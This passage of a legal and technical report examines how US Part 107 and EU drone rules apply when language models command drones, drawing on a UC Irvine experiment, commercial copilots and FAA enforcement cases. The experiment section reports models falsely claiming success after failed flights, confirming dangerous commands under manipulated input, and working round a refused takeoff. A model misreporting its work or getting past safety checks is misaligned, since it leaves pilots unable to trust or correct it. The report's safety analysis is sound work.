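The rules for the specific category are in *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* and the points that follow it. Under point UAS.SPEC.050(1)(b), the operator must either designate a remote pilot for each flight or, for an autonomous operation, ensure that the pilot's tasks and responsibilities are properly allocated in every phase of the flight. EU law thus allows a flight with no remote pilot, but Part 107 does not.

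The tasks to allocate are mainly those in points (2) and (3) of UAS.SPEC.060. Before the flight, somebody must get up-to-date information on airspace restrictions, check that the surroundings match the conditions of the authorisation, ensure that the drone is safe to fly, and pass information to air traffic services where required. During the flight, somebody must keep the drone within the authorised limits and the airspace restrictions, avoid crewed aircraft, stop if continuing may be dangerous, follow the operator's procedures, and keep away from emergency responders. The authorisation sets the conditions in place of the open category's general requirements to keep the drone in sight and be able to maintain control, which the list does not repeat.

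For an autonomous survey of the warehouse, the firm could have a planner in the office check the airspace and a technician on site inspect the drone. The autopilot could enforce a boundary around the roof. The task of avoiding a helicopter is harder to assign. A language model may respond too late, so the firm would need detection equipment or a location where crewed aircraft don't fly. A person or program must also decide when to end the flight. A conventional monitoring program that lands the drone when a limit is crossed would be easier to defend than relying on the model to assess its own performance.

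The regulation does not specify whether each task must go to a human. EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* directs operators to allocate functions and responsibilities according to the drone's level of autonomy, which suggests that software can perform some of them. But the operator remains responsible for allocating them properly. If it gives collision avoidance to a model that can't do it, the operator has failed in its own duty.

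EASA offers little further help. In guidance from 2019, it explained that aviation and other fields had not yet agreed on what autonomy means or how humans should interact with autonomous systems, and it promised guidance once they had. Until there is enough experience, EASA expects highly autonomous flights to need an authorisation rather than just a declaration.

The option to allocate tasks exists only for flights that are autonomous under Article 2(17). If a firm's contractor is indoors with a working stop control, the flight isn't autonomous, because someone can intervene. The firm must therefore designate a pilot, who must do the monitoring. Removing the stop control would make the same flight autonomous, but the firm would then have to persuade an authority that the drone is safe when nobody can stop it.

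### How the risk assessment would treat the model

Most applicants assess their flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted a European edition of version 2.5 in September 2025. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA as an acceptable means of compliance, so an operator may propose another method that meets the regulation. SORA's target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours.

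The firm describes the operation, then works out two risk classes. The ground risk class depends on the size and speed of the drone and how many people are below. The air risk class depends on how often a crewed aircraft is likely to come near. After allowing for precautions, the firm combines the two classes into a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence it needs. With a final ground risk class of 4 and the second-lowest air risk class, the warehouse flight would be at level III. Up to that level, the evidence about the drone's design consists mostly of declarations. Level IV requires EASA to verify the design, and levels V and VI require a full type certificate, as for larger aircraft.

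Neither risk class depends on whether a person or a language model sends the commands. But if the pilot or an observer can see the drone and scan the sky, EASA lets the operator lower the initial air risk class by one step, though not to the lowest class.

The model matters more in the eighth step, containment, which means keeping the drone inside its planned area. At the low and medium levels of containment, a probable single failure of the drone system, or of any external system supporting the flight, must not send the drone outside that area. Alternatively, the operator can show that the drone would leave the area less than once in 1,000 flight hours. A model on a provider's server is presumably an external system, so the operator must consider what happens if the server stops responding.

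A bad command is harder to classify. In the SORA glossary, a failure means a component no longer functions as intended, and an error may cause a failure but is not one itself. A server crash is clearly a failure, but a model that is running normally and chooses a position several kilometres away has arguably made an error, which the single-failure test might miss.

The medium and high levels of containment partly close this gap. If software development errors could directly send the drone beyond its safety buffer, the developer must have followed a standard that the authority recognises. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to meet this requirement. The practical solution is to add a safeguard that prevents the model's mistakes from directly taking the drone past the buffer. EASA's example is an independent system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its planned area. A tether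 would also work.

The width of the buffer depends partly on delays in the system. The firm can calculate a safe buffer for a stop control with a known delay, but not for a stop command that passes through the model, because the model has no guaranteed response time.

The ninth step is a list of 17 safety objectives, several of which concern human error. One calls for automatic protection against control inputs that would take the drone beyond its safe speed or structural limits. EASA wrote it for mistakes by a remote pilot, and it doesn't apply if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the loop. The protection would presumably work on a model's inputs too, but it wouldn't detect a flight to the wrong place that stayed within those limits. Another objective covers equipment that catches human mistakes, including features that make a person acknowledge an action. An approval button resembles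 such a feature if the contractor reads what is on the screen. The interface also must not confuse the crew or cause unreasonable fatigue, and fatigue could be a problem after several hundred approvals in a day.

Test flights can support some of these claims if they total 30 hours for level I, 300 for level II or 3,000 for level III, all without a failure. The numbers are based on the odds of such a run. A system that failed once every 1,000 hours on average would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of flying 3,000 hours without a failure, so a clean record of that length gives 95% confidence that the true rate is lower.

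That confidence applies only to the system that flew those hours. EASA requires the designer to confirm that any later configuration change doesn't undermine the result. A chatbot provider may replace the model without consulting a drone manufacturer, and the earlier flight hours then provide little evidence about the new model. The firm may also need an updated authorisation, because a change that affects the risk assessment's assumptions counts as significant. The firm can reduce both problems by using a fixed version of the model and basing its safety case on limits that the model can't alter.

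The international version of SORA contained detailed cybersecurity requirements, but EASA removed them as out of proportion to the risk. EASA still recommends that operators look for vulnerabilities, particularly above level III. A warehouse survey at level III is just below the levels EASA emphasizes, even though a model that reads outside text could follow instructions from someone other than the contractor. EASA has also proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. The drone blog post *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* predicts that this guidance will affect more autonomous drones.

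### The four arrangements in Europe

The draft arrangement fits the open category if the drone is suitable and its manual doesn't prohibit the software. The contractor has read and uploaded the route, so the flight is automatic even under EASA's narrower description. The firm can also use this arrangement in the specific category with a designated pilot, and the known route makes the risk assessment easier.

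Having the pilot approve each command the model proposes is probably lawful in the open category too. As in the US, the main difficulty is watching the sky while reading the proposals. An observer may help, but EASA requires the observer to stand beside the pilot, who remains responsible for the safety of the flight.

The watched arrangement is not autonomous under Article 2(17) if the contractor has a stop control that bypasses the model, but it still may not comply over the car park. With a C1 drone, the pilot must reasonably expect before takeoff that the drone won't fly over any uninvolved person. A contractor who doesn't know the route can hardly expect that unless the autopilot confines the drone to the roof or the car park is empty. In the specific category, an authority could accept the arrangement if the firm showed that the autopilot's boundary and the stop control work.

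An unwatched flight breaks the open category's line-of-sight rule, whether or not it is autonomous. In the specific category, the firm can lawfully either have a remote pilot monitor the drone on instruments, beyond visual line of sight, or seek authorisation for an autonomous operation and allocate the pilot's tasks. A contractor who chats with the client while the drone flies does not meet the conditions of either option.

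| Arrangement | US Part 107 | EU open category | EU specific category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Complies | Complies with a suitable drone | Possible with a designated pilot |
| Approval | Probably complies | Probably complies | Possible with a designated pilot |
| Watched | Doubtful, especially near people | Not autonomous in law, but doubtful near people | Possible if the authority accepts the limits and stop control |
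| Unwatched | Does not comply; a waiver can lift the line-of-sight rule but not the pilot's duties | Does not comply | Only if a pilot monitors remotely, or if the authorisation covers an autonomous flight with the tasks allocated |

For flights within sight of the pilot, US and EU rules lead to similar results, although European contractors must pay more attention to the drone's label and manual. The rules differ most when nobody can intervene. Part 107 always requires a pilot who can direct the drone, but an EU authority can approve a flight without one, and the operator then has to show who or what will do each part of the pilot's job.

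## The UC Irvine experiment: what human control looked like when language models flew drones

US and European law both assume that a remote pilot can follow a flight and stop it in time. Ramos Silva and Burke, at the University of California, Irvine, made some of the few available measurements of flights commanded by a language model. They were testing software, so the human pilot plays only a small part in the study. Their results still show what information a supervising pilot would get, how late a typed order might take effect, and which safeguards worked without depending on the model.

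### How the tests worked

Ramos Silva and Burke gave the models ten missions, each described in a single paragraph of plain English. The models flew the drones by sending commands through DroneServer, the researchers' command-checking server. In the simplest mission, the model had to take the drone up to 20 metres, hold it there for about ten seconds and land. Others included flying a 60-metre square, finding the nearest hospital with a map service, and supervising a survey of 16 waypoints. Two of the ten were safety tests, which a model passed if the dangerous action didn't happen.

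Most trials were simulated flights on ArduPilot and PX4. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew eight of the missions up to five times on each autopilot, which produced 863 scored trials. Smaller groups of flights brought the total to 1,037.

Nobody supervised the simulated flights, so they resemble the unwatched arrangement. The software gave the model its mission, then sent no further instructions until the model declared that it had finished or reached a limit on rounds, time or cost. Ramos Silva and Burke judged each flight from records the model couldn't alter: a separate recording of the drone's position and condition, the server's log, and the messages sent to the autopilot. They kept the model's closing report separately and compared it with those records.

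On the six routine missions, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4. Those figures exclude whether the model held the drone in place for ten seconds in the first mission. When the hold is counted, only one model reached 90% on ArduPilot and three did on PX4.

The real flights were closer to the watched arrangement. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors, and the team tested it on both aircraft. Six models flew two quadcopters, each under 250 grams, in a netted outdoor cage about 6 metres across. Flights were limited to 3 metres in height and 2 metres per second. The models passed 25 of 27 scored trials. In one task, the model rolled an imaginary die to choose a compass direction and moved the drone one metre that way.

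### Knowing where the drone is

Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the user that the mission had succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In five, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In another 23, the server had sent a true but easily misread message, most often "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the drone hadn't yet moved. Nothing from the server supported the other 34 claims. One model declared its mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

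Pilots could easily come to trust these reports, because most of them are true. If the models reported success on all 913 trials that passed, about one success report in 16 was false, so a contractor could read a dozen accurate reports before seeing a false one.

The line-of-sight rule protects against this. A contractor standing in the car park can see that the drone hasn't come back, whatever the chat window shows. A contractor working indoors, under a US waiver or a European authorisation, should check the position on the ground station's map instead of relying on the model.

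The models were also poor at timing. They were asked to hold the drone for ten seconds, but came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. In 53 trials they ended the hold before eight seconds, and the holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A model has no clock and can only let time pass by calling another function, such as a status check, so the length of the hold depends on how many calls it makes and how long each round takes.

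If the contractor asks the model to wait ten seconds at the corner of the warehouse so that a lorry can leave, the drone might well set off while the lorry is still below, because the median hold in the tests was 8.3 seconds. It would be safer for the contractor to pause the drone from the ground station and release it once the lorry has gone.

In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the model made a related mistake. It treated a command as finished once it had been accepted, and sent the next one too early. A drone that a contractor expects to fly around a mast could cut the corner instead.

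### Ordering the drone to stop

The FAA expects the pilot to be able to order an immediate landing. In the UC Irvine system, a model can request an emergency stop, but this takes at least one round, and cutting the motors takes two because the server requires confirmation. Ramos Silva and Burke consider this the weakest stop in their system. The server's checks, which can refuse a new command, add only about 0.12 milliseconds, but a refusal doesn't stop a drone that is already moving.

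The delay matters most when somebody is nearby. Suppose the contractor's drone is flying at 5 metres per second towards a person 30 metres away, the distance a C2 drone normally has to keep from people in Europe. The contractor takes two seconds to react, the figure EASA uses for flights in subcategory A3. The drone covers 10 metres in that time and keeps going until the stop command reaches it.

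For a direct radio command, 0.05 seconds is a reasonable estimate at short range. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, measured a 51-millisecond round trip for a status query to a small consumer drone. The drone also needs room to brake, and Antigravity (2026) tells users of its A1 consumer drone to allow at least 10 metres. That is probably generous at 5 metres per second, but it adds the same distance to every case.

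| How the stop command travels | Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Total, with 10 m for reaction and 10 m for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio command | 0.05 s | 0.25 m | About 20 m |
| One round through the fastest model | 0.6 s | 3 m | 23 m |
| One round through the slowest model | 3.1 s | 15.5 m | 35.5 m |
| Two rounds through the slowest model | 6.2 s | 31 m | 51 m |

With a direct command, the drone stops about 10 metres short of the person, but with the slowest model it reaches them before stopping. The last row applies if the contractor's message arrives just after the model has started a round and the software can't interrupt it. The model delays are medians, so about half of all rounds take longer, and the table excludes the time it takes to type the message.

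A typed stop command would have been too slow even in the cage. At the limit of 2 metres per second, a drone travels 6.2 metres, roughly the width of the cage, while the slowest model completes one round. The safety pilot's radio switch avoided that delay. But if the contractor cut the motors 20 metres above the warehouse, the drone would fall for about two seconds and land up to 10 metres further on.

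Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that any flight outside an experiment needs a stop mechanism that has a guaranteed response time and depends on neither the model nor the server. The server does accept a model's emergency request to land or return without requiring confirmation. If its information about the drone is out of date, it refuses commands that start movement but still accepts those that bring the drone back.

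### Noticing that a flight has become dangerous

A pilot who must discontinue a dangerous flight has to know that it is dangerous. In the UC Irvine tests, the server blocked dangerous movements without alerting anyone. In one safety mission, the model was ordered to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted area. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials and the server rejected the command in the other 62, so no drone left the area. When Ramos Silva and Burke ran the same mission through an older server without this boundary check, drones left the area in 9 of 30 trials.

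When the server refused a command, it sent the model the reason and a suggested remedy, and the model could try something else. The server refused at least one command in 27 of the routine trials, and the models still completed 22 of those trials.

It also hides a warning from the pilot. If a contractor learned that the model had just tried to fly the drone 50 kilometres away, they would have reason to think the system unsafe and would probably have to end the flight under Part 107. They would have no such reason if they saw only the drone hovering a little longer than usual.

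In one of the real flights, a model found that the drone was already armed, meaning its motors were enabled, and that the server had refused its takeoff command. It checked the flight mode and used a different movement command to make the drone climb. Ramos Silva and Burke give this as an example of what a model can do that a script can't. A pilot might have wanted to find out why the takeoff command had failed before letting the drone leave the ground.

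EASA's draft guidance for the most automated systems describes an independent oversight system that monitors the AI, overrides it when necessary and alerts the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that their server doesn't alert the operator. Adding an alert looks fairly easy, since the server already logs every call and could show refused commands on the pilot's screen.

Confirmation requests also went to the model instead of a person. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server sent an "are you sure?" message, and the model could confirm by repeating the request. This prevented accidental commands, but some models given manipulated input confirmed dangerous commands and carried them out. A firm that buys a system advertised as requiring confirmation should therefore check that the confirmation comes from a person.

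The study also gives a little evidence on whether a model could take over the pilot's monitoring, which European law might allow in an authorised autonomous operation. In the survey mission, a model started the flight, supervised it and landed the drone, but only three of nine scored trials passed. Nine trials are too few for a reliable failure rate, but an operator could hardly use them to show that a model can monitor a flight in the pilot's place.

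### How far the results apply to ordinary flights

Only 27 of the scored trials were real flights, and those were low, slow and inside a cage. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote and ran all the tests. They relaxed some scoring rules after seeing results, and after fixing faults in the server they repeated failed trials but not successful ones. Some of the pass rates are therefore probably too high. However, a server fault caused 13 of the failures on PX4, and the model's flight plan was correct in 11 of those.

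The server's protection also has gaps. Its boundary is two-dimensional, with a separate height limit, and it doesn't check commands that another program sends straight to the autopilot. This lets a pilot override the model from an ordinary ground station, but the boundary can't prevent the pilot's own mistakes.

The study's main limitation for the legal question is that it didn't measure human performance. Ramos Silva and Burke didn't test how quickly a safety pilot notices a wrong turn, or whether reading the model's messages slows the pilot down. They also didn't test a change of plan during a flight, so the stopping distances above are calculations based on the length of a round. Newer models may respond faster and make fewer mistakes, but a lower median delay wouldn't guarantee the pilot a maximum delay.

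The study also casts doubt on whether a model needs to send live commands on a routine job. A conventional script passed all eight missions it flew on ArduPilot, faster than the models and with exact timing. The contractor already knows where the roof is, so the model can draft the route and leave the flight to the autopilot with little loss. A model is more useful when the destination is unknown at the start, as in the hospital mission, but the models passed only 37 of 51 trials there.

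### Why a valid command can still be wrong

Requiring a human to approve each command would put a person back in control only if that person could recognise a bad command. An earlier experiment suggests recognising one is difficult. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (Lim, Khor and colleagues, 2025), pairs of small models searched for an object with a simulated quadcopter. One model looked for the object in the camera images, and the other could tell the drone to turn or to move forwards or backwards. Each pair made 20 attempts.

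Three of the four language models produced valid commands every time, yet the best pair completed only eight of its 20 missions (40%). A command counted as valid if it had the right format and stayed within the permitted range. Lim and colleagues didn't score whether the angle or distance was right for the drone's position. In some failed missions the drone stopped short of the target or overshot it, and in others the vision model missed the object or reported one that wasn't there.

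A contractor approving commands one at a time would face the same problem. "Move forward 2 metres" looks harmless, but the contractor can't judge it without knowing how far the drone is from the wall. An approval screen would be more useful if it showed on a map where the command would take the drone.

Lim and colleagues used models that could run on a single graphics card in 2025, so the 40% success rate is a poor guide to the best models now. For the contractor's purposes, the stop in their real flights was better than the switch at UC Irvine. If a crash looked likely, a human operator could change the flight mode, which made the drone hover and immediately returned it to manual control.

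### What companies tell their customers

Several companies now sell software that accepts typed or spoken flight requests. In spring 2026, the drone maker DJI added an assistant called Copilot to FlightHub 2, its platform for remote drone operations. According to DJI Enterprise's April *DJI FlightHub 2 Update* (2026), Copilot can launch and control missions from requests such as "Circle the annotated search zone at 50 meters."

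DJI later extended Copilot to draft complete routes. DJI Enterprise's August *DJI FlightHub 2 Update* (2026) tells the operator to review eight items by hand before flying one, including airspace restrictions, obstacles, battery range and weather. DJI describes Copilot as a planning aid that doesn't replace this review, so for these routes the product follows the draft arrangement.

Direct requests are closer to the approval arrangement. According to *AI Drone Operations with DJI FlightHub 2 Copilot*, a guide from the reseller gnss.ae, the operator must approve every takeoff and every flight to a destination. An Emergency Stop communicates directly with the aircraft, and taking manual control through FlightHub 2 immediately suspends Copilot. This design avoids two of the weaknesses in the UC Irvine system because a person gives the approval and the stop bypasses the model.

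The guide also lists "Emergency stop" among the phrases an operator can give Copilot, and a spoken version might take the slower route through the model. The guide may not match the current software, because gnss.ae says Copilot can't launch stored missions, while one of DJI's own examples is a request to start a scheduled survey route.

FlytBase, which makes software for managing drones and their docking stations, also promises that its Copilot acts only after the user confirms. One of its examples is a request to send a drone to a gate, wait for something to enter a zone, take a photo and email a report. If the user confirms the whole plan at the start, the drone might act on it much later, when conditions around the gate have changed. The pilot would still have to monitor the flight.

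The Antigravity A1, a consumer drone, also accepts spoken commands. DroneDJ's *Antigravity A1 drone gets major upgrade with AI editing, Voice Control* (2026) describes an update that lets users order the drone to return home by voice, and Antigravity's manual lists takeoff among the spoken commands. The voice assistant may use simple speech recognition without a language model. Users can stop the drone in flight without the assistant by pressing a separate brake button on the hand controller. Antigravity warns that automatic obstacle avoidance can't replace manual control and judgment.

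None of these companies presents its assistant as the pilot. DJI calls the person giving the instructions the "operator" and tells customers to follow local drone laws, but its two announcements don't identify the remote pilot. In Europe, an employee who approves a Copilot flight, monitors it and can take over would be the remote pilot, and their firm would be the operator.

In the guide, gnss.ae suggests that Copilot could make remote operations more accessible to teams without experienced pilots. Under Part 107, such a team would still need a certificated pilot in command.

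## Enforcement cases against drone pilots and operators

The FAA was pursuing drone pilots years before anyone could fly a drone with a language model, and none of the cases described here involves one. In two of them, the manufacturer's software failed to keep a drone out of a forbidden area, but both pilots still pleaded guilty.

### From investigation to appeal

The FAA can respond to a violation with compliance action, administrative action or legal enforcement action. Compliance action usually means counselling or extra training, and administrative action usually means a warning letter. Legal enforcement action can end in a civil penalty or the loss of the pilot's certificate.

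Until January 2026, a careless drone pilot who was willing and able to follow the rules could expect compliance action, such as counselling. That month, the FAA told its staff to take legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. Most drone violations therefore no longer qualify for counselling, according to a policy notice in the Federal Register (2026). Under the old policy, a contractor whose language model sent a drone off course once, and who then corrected the settings, would have been a good candidate for counselling.

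Legal action begins with an investigator's report. If managers find the report sufficient, they send it to the FAA's lawyers, who check the evidence and may propose a fine, a suspension or a revocation. The lawyers can also revoke the certificate by emergency order.

Pilots can appeal a certificate suspension or revocation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Where they can contest a fine depends on which certificate they hold. The U.S. Code lets a "pilot" appeal a fine to the NTSB, but defines a pilot as someone certificated under Part 61, the rules for people who fly crewed aircraft. A contractor with only a Part 107 certificate would apparently go before an administrative law judge instead, and could then appeal to the head of the FAA. Both routes can lead to federal court. If the FAA seeks more than $100,000 from an individual, or more than $1.2 million from a large company,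 the case must start in federal district court.

### What a violation can cost

The FAA warns drone operators of fines of up to $75,000 per violation, a limit set by the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. Most people who fly drones face a much lower limit, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024).

| Who broke the rule | Maximum per violation |
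|---|---|
| A company that is not a small business | $75,000 |
| A small business, or an individual who is not serving as an airman | $17,062 |
| An airman serving as an airman | $1,875 |
| Anyone whose drone knowingly or recklessly interferes with firefighting, police or emergency work | $26,116 |

CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still listed the $75,000 limit in February 2026.

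The contractor holds a certificate and is in command of the flight, so they probably count as an airman serving as an airman. The FAA could then fine the contractor's firm about nine times as much per violation as it could fine the contractor. But it can also suspend the contractor's certificate, and a few months without paid flying could easily cost them more than a $1,875 fine.

The totals can exceed these limits because every flight counts separately and one flight can break several rules. The fines the FAA announced for 2025 covered 18 operations and ranged from $1,771 to $36,770. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The FAA also acted against the licences of eight remote pilots. Two flights near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, led to different sanctions, a fine of $20,371 for one and the loss of a licence for the other.

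In an earlier group of cases, the FAA (2024) proposed penalties totalling $341,413 against 27 people, an average of about $12,600 each. Companies may face much larger penalties. *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines* (Dorenkamp, 2026) reports a drone manufacturer's statement that one agricultural drone company is facing a fine of nearly $290,000.

### What DETER changed

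Because more cases were going to lawyers, the FAA needed a faster way to settle them. In April 2026, it launched the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response (DETER) programme for "certain minor drone violations" (FAA, 2026). DETER offers first-time violators a smaller fine or a shorter suspension if they accept liability.

Only individuals can use DETER, and only once. The FAA chooses the places and times DETER covers, starting with those where it expects many drones. The programme's exclusions include weaponised drones, offences involving alcohol or drugs, particularly egregious conduct, and flights that break the temporary restrictions around the President.

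The FAA sends the pilot a notice that lists the violations and the proposed sanction. The pilot has ten days from the date of the notice to sign it and pay the fine, hand in the certificate or complete any required corrective action. By signing, the pilot accepts a finding of violation, which stays on their record, and gives up all rights to appeal. A pilot who refuses goes through the ordinary process, in which the FAA may add charges.

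The offer would reach the contractor before anyone had worked out what the model did, and ten days is a short time to get records from the model's provider and find out whether the prompt, the software or the pilot was at fault. A contractor who signs can't later argue that the model caused the violation. The contractor's firm can't use DETER, so it could still be fighting its own case after its pilot had settled.

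### Careless flights and unauthorised flights

The leading decision on whether a drone counts as an aircraft is the NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The FAA had ordered Raphael Pirker to pay $10,000 for a 2011 flight around the University of Virginia, which a client was paying him to film. It alleged that he flew the drone through a tunnel with moving vehicles, passed within about 100 feet of an active heliport and steered straight at a person, who had to dodge. The FAA charged him with careless or reckless operation under section 91.13(a), the general aviation rule that section 107.23(a) now mirrors for small drones.

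Pirker argued that the rule covers aircraft and that he had been flying a model aircraft, not that he had flown carefully. An administrative law judge agreed, reasoning that the FAA's interpretation of "aircraft" would extend to a paper aeroplane. The NTSB reversed the decision because the law defines an aircraft as any device used for flight, with or without people on board. Under that definition, a drone is still an aircraft when a language model chooses its commands.

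The FAA didn't have to show that Pirker meant to endanger anyone, since carelessness is enough. The NTSB sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had been careless or reckless, but the parties settled before the hearing. The decision establishes that the rule against careless or reckless operation applies to drones, but it doesn't settle how careful a drone pilot has to be.

Penalties can grow quickly when a firm repeats a violation. In 2015, the FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against SkyPan International, an aerial photography company in Chicago, for 65 flights over about three years, or roughly $29,000 per flight. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAA Proposes Record $1.9 Million Civil Penalty Against UAS Operator SkyPan International*, the FAA alleged that the flights were unauthorised and also careless or reckless. To prove that a flight was unauthorised, the FAA needed to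 show only that the company flew without permission, whatever anyone there knew or intended.

SkyPan settled in January 2017 for $200,000, about a tenth of the original figure. According to sUAS News' *FAA and Skypan International, Inc., Reach Agreement on Unmanned Aircraft Enforcement Cases* (2017), it also agreed to pay another $150,000 if it broke aviation rules in the following year, and $150,000 more if it broke the agreement. The company neither admitted nor contested the allegations (AVweb, *SkyPan Settles With FAA Over Drone Photo Flights*), so no judge ruled on them. SkyPan's business resembled the warehouse job, and the FAA pursued the company, not just the people who flew its drones.

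Michael DiCiurcio posted videos of his drone flights over Philadelphia on YouTube. The FAA warned him in writing and gave him counselling and education, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States Files Lawsuit Against Philadelphia Resident, Alleging Violations of FAA Regulations* (2024). The government then sued him, alleging that he flew in controlled airspace near the airport, flew over people and cars, and operated in a careless or reckless manner. It also cited a flight in which he allegedly lost control and the drone drifted over the city, although by then he was no longer directing it.

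Philadelphia Today's *Philadelphia Drone Pilot and YouTuber Faces $182K Fine For Violations* (2024) reports that DiCiurcio, a drone pilot and YouTuber, faced a fine of about $182,000 when the suit began. The published terms of the final judgment don't include a payment. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Consent Judgment Entered Against Philadelphia Drone Flyer For Violations of FAA Regulations* (2025), he admitted every allegation about his conduct, promised never to fly a drone in the United States again and agreed to take down his YouTube channel. He also gave up drones he had already surrendered after a judge held him in contempt for disobeying an earlier order.

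The earlier warnings would have made it hard for DiCiurcio to claim he didn't know the rules. A chat history that records the model's earlier mistakes could count as the same kind of warning for a contractor.

Lawsuits like this one are unusual. The FAA filed only 13 civil penalty cases against drone users in the 2023 fiscal year, according to The Washington Times (2024).

### Akemann and the geofence

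On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades wildfire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting aircraft with two people on board and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. The FAA had temporarily banned drones from the area.

Federal prosecutors charged Akemann under the U.S. Code's *Unsafe operation of unmanned aircraft*. The offence covers drone operators who knowingly or recklessly interfere with a crewed aircraft in a way that puts the people in it in immediate danger. Prosecutors relied on recklessness, which generally means ignoring a serious known risk, so they didn't have to show that Akemann wanted to hit the aircraft or knew it was there. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty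 to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he admitted that his conduct was reckless and illegal.

Akemann's drone had a geofence, a feature built in by the manufacturer, DJI, that should stop the drone from entering restricted areas. His lawyers said he relied on the geofence and it failed, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025). They presented this as a mitigating factor, a reason for a lighter sentence rather than an acquittal.

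A judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention. He also had to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and for the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded aircraft. According to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), the judge said that the drone flight could have brought the aircraft down and that a prison sentence was necessary to deter others. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison. The judge's reported reasons don't include the geofence, though it may have contributed to the shorter sentence.

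### Blaming the software

No pilot in these cases escaped a penalty by blaming automation, a software fault or a missing geofence. Akemann came closest to making that argument, but it was weak in his case. A geofence is a backup for a pilot who has already checked the airspace, and flying a drone towards a wildfire until it was out of sight would have been reckless even if the software had worked.

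Another pilot, Pan, flew a DJI drone near Cape Canaveral, and its geofence didn't stop him either. DroneDJ reports that he pleaded guilty to three counts of photographing defence installations. Investigators had found satellite images of the area on his phone, which suggested he knew what he was flying over.

Four days after Akemann's crash, DJI announced that its US drones would stop blocking flights into restricted zones and would only warn the pilot. The company said it had planned the change for months. IDGA reports that DJI's policy head, Adam Welsh, justified it on the principle that "the operator is responsible for complying with rules". Akemann's argument is now harder for DJI pilots to make, because they can't claim to have relied on a barrier that the manufacturer has removed.

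A warning can also become evidence against the pilot. In a case about a flight near the Boston Marathon, the Justice Department alleged that the drone's controller had displayed a warning to the pilot, Nip, that he was in a restricted zone. A contractor who lets the model continue after a chat interface displays a similar alert will find it hard to blame the model.

Switching off a safeguard makes an airspace violation worse. A man named Zhou flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California and admitted installing software to override its altitude limits. He received four months in jail for an airspace violation, according to the US Air Force investigators' account, *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*. A contractor who removed the autopilot's boundary so that the model could finish a job would create similar evidence.

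A software fault could still help a careful pilot. Suppose that the contractor checked the airspace, set a boundary that the model couldn't change and tested it, but a bug in the autopilot let the drone cross into restricted airspace. The contractor pressed stop at once. It would be difficult to call that careless. The FAA could still prove the airspace violation, but the contractor would have a good argument for a small penalty. Before 2026, an inspector might have settled such a case with a conversation. The inspector must now pass it to the lawyers, so the fault is more likely to reduce the sanction than to prevent the case.

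### Proving that a model sent the command

The FAA's list of cases for 2025 doesn't mention a language model. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the agency publishes only a line or two about each case. The agency also doesn't name the people it proposes to penalize, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA proposes civil penalties against 27 people for violating drone regulations* points out. An inspector could already have handled a flight like the contractor's without the public learning that a chatbot was involved.

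The FAA can prove a simple airspace violation from the drone's position and the identity of the person in command, without knowing what the model did. Remote ID, the signal that most drones must broadcast, helps with both because it gives the location of the drone and of its control station or takeoff point. But it shows the location of the laptop rather than the contractor, so if the contractor had left the laptop in the car park and gone inside, the data would look the same as for a properly watched flight.

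Proving carelessness takes more evidence. The contractor's prompt would show whether they asked for the roof or for something across the boundary. The autopilot's log would show which commands arrived and when, but it might not show who sent them, since a model can use the same link and message format as the pilot. To identify the sender, an investigator would need the log of the software between the model and the drone, including any commands that software refused. The model's own account would be a poor substitute because models in the UC Irvine tests often reported success after failing. The investigator would also want the model's version, the limits in force, the alerts on the contractor's screen and the time the contractor pressed stop.

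Investigators already collect this kind of material. In Zhou's case, they recovered more than 2,000 photographs with location data, his online searches about the rules for flying over the base, and messages about getting around altitude limits. A conversation with a language model could reveal even more, because it might contain both the pilot's intentions and the instructions that moved the drone.

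The records may not last, however. Some will be on the contractor's laptop and others on the provider's servers, where the provider decides how long to keep them. The FAA generally has two years to start a civil penalty case against a Part 107 pilot or a firm. Part 107 doesn't require the contractor to save chat logs, but a careful firm would keep them for at least that long. The logs could show that the contractor gave a sensible instruction and reacted quickly, or that the contractor approved the fatal command without reading it. A firm that deleted them after an accident would invite suspicion.

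### How the warehouse flight would be charged

In summer 2026, a 26-year-old man who was trying to film a church in Houston faced charges for flying too close to a World Cup event, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). The contractor could end up in a similar situation. Suppose a temporary flight restriction begins 60 metres beyond the warehouse. The contractor asks only for pictures of the roof, but the model picks a position inside the restricted area and sends the drone there at 5 metres per second.

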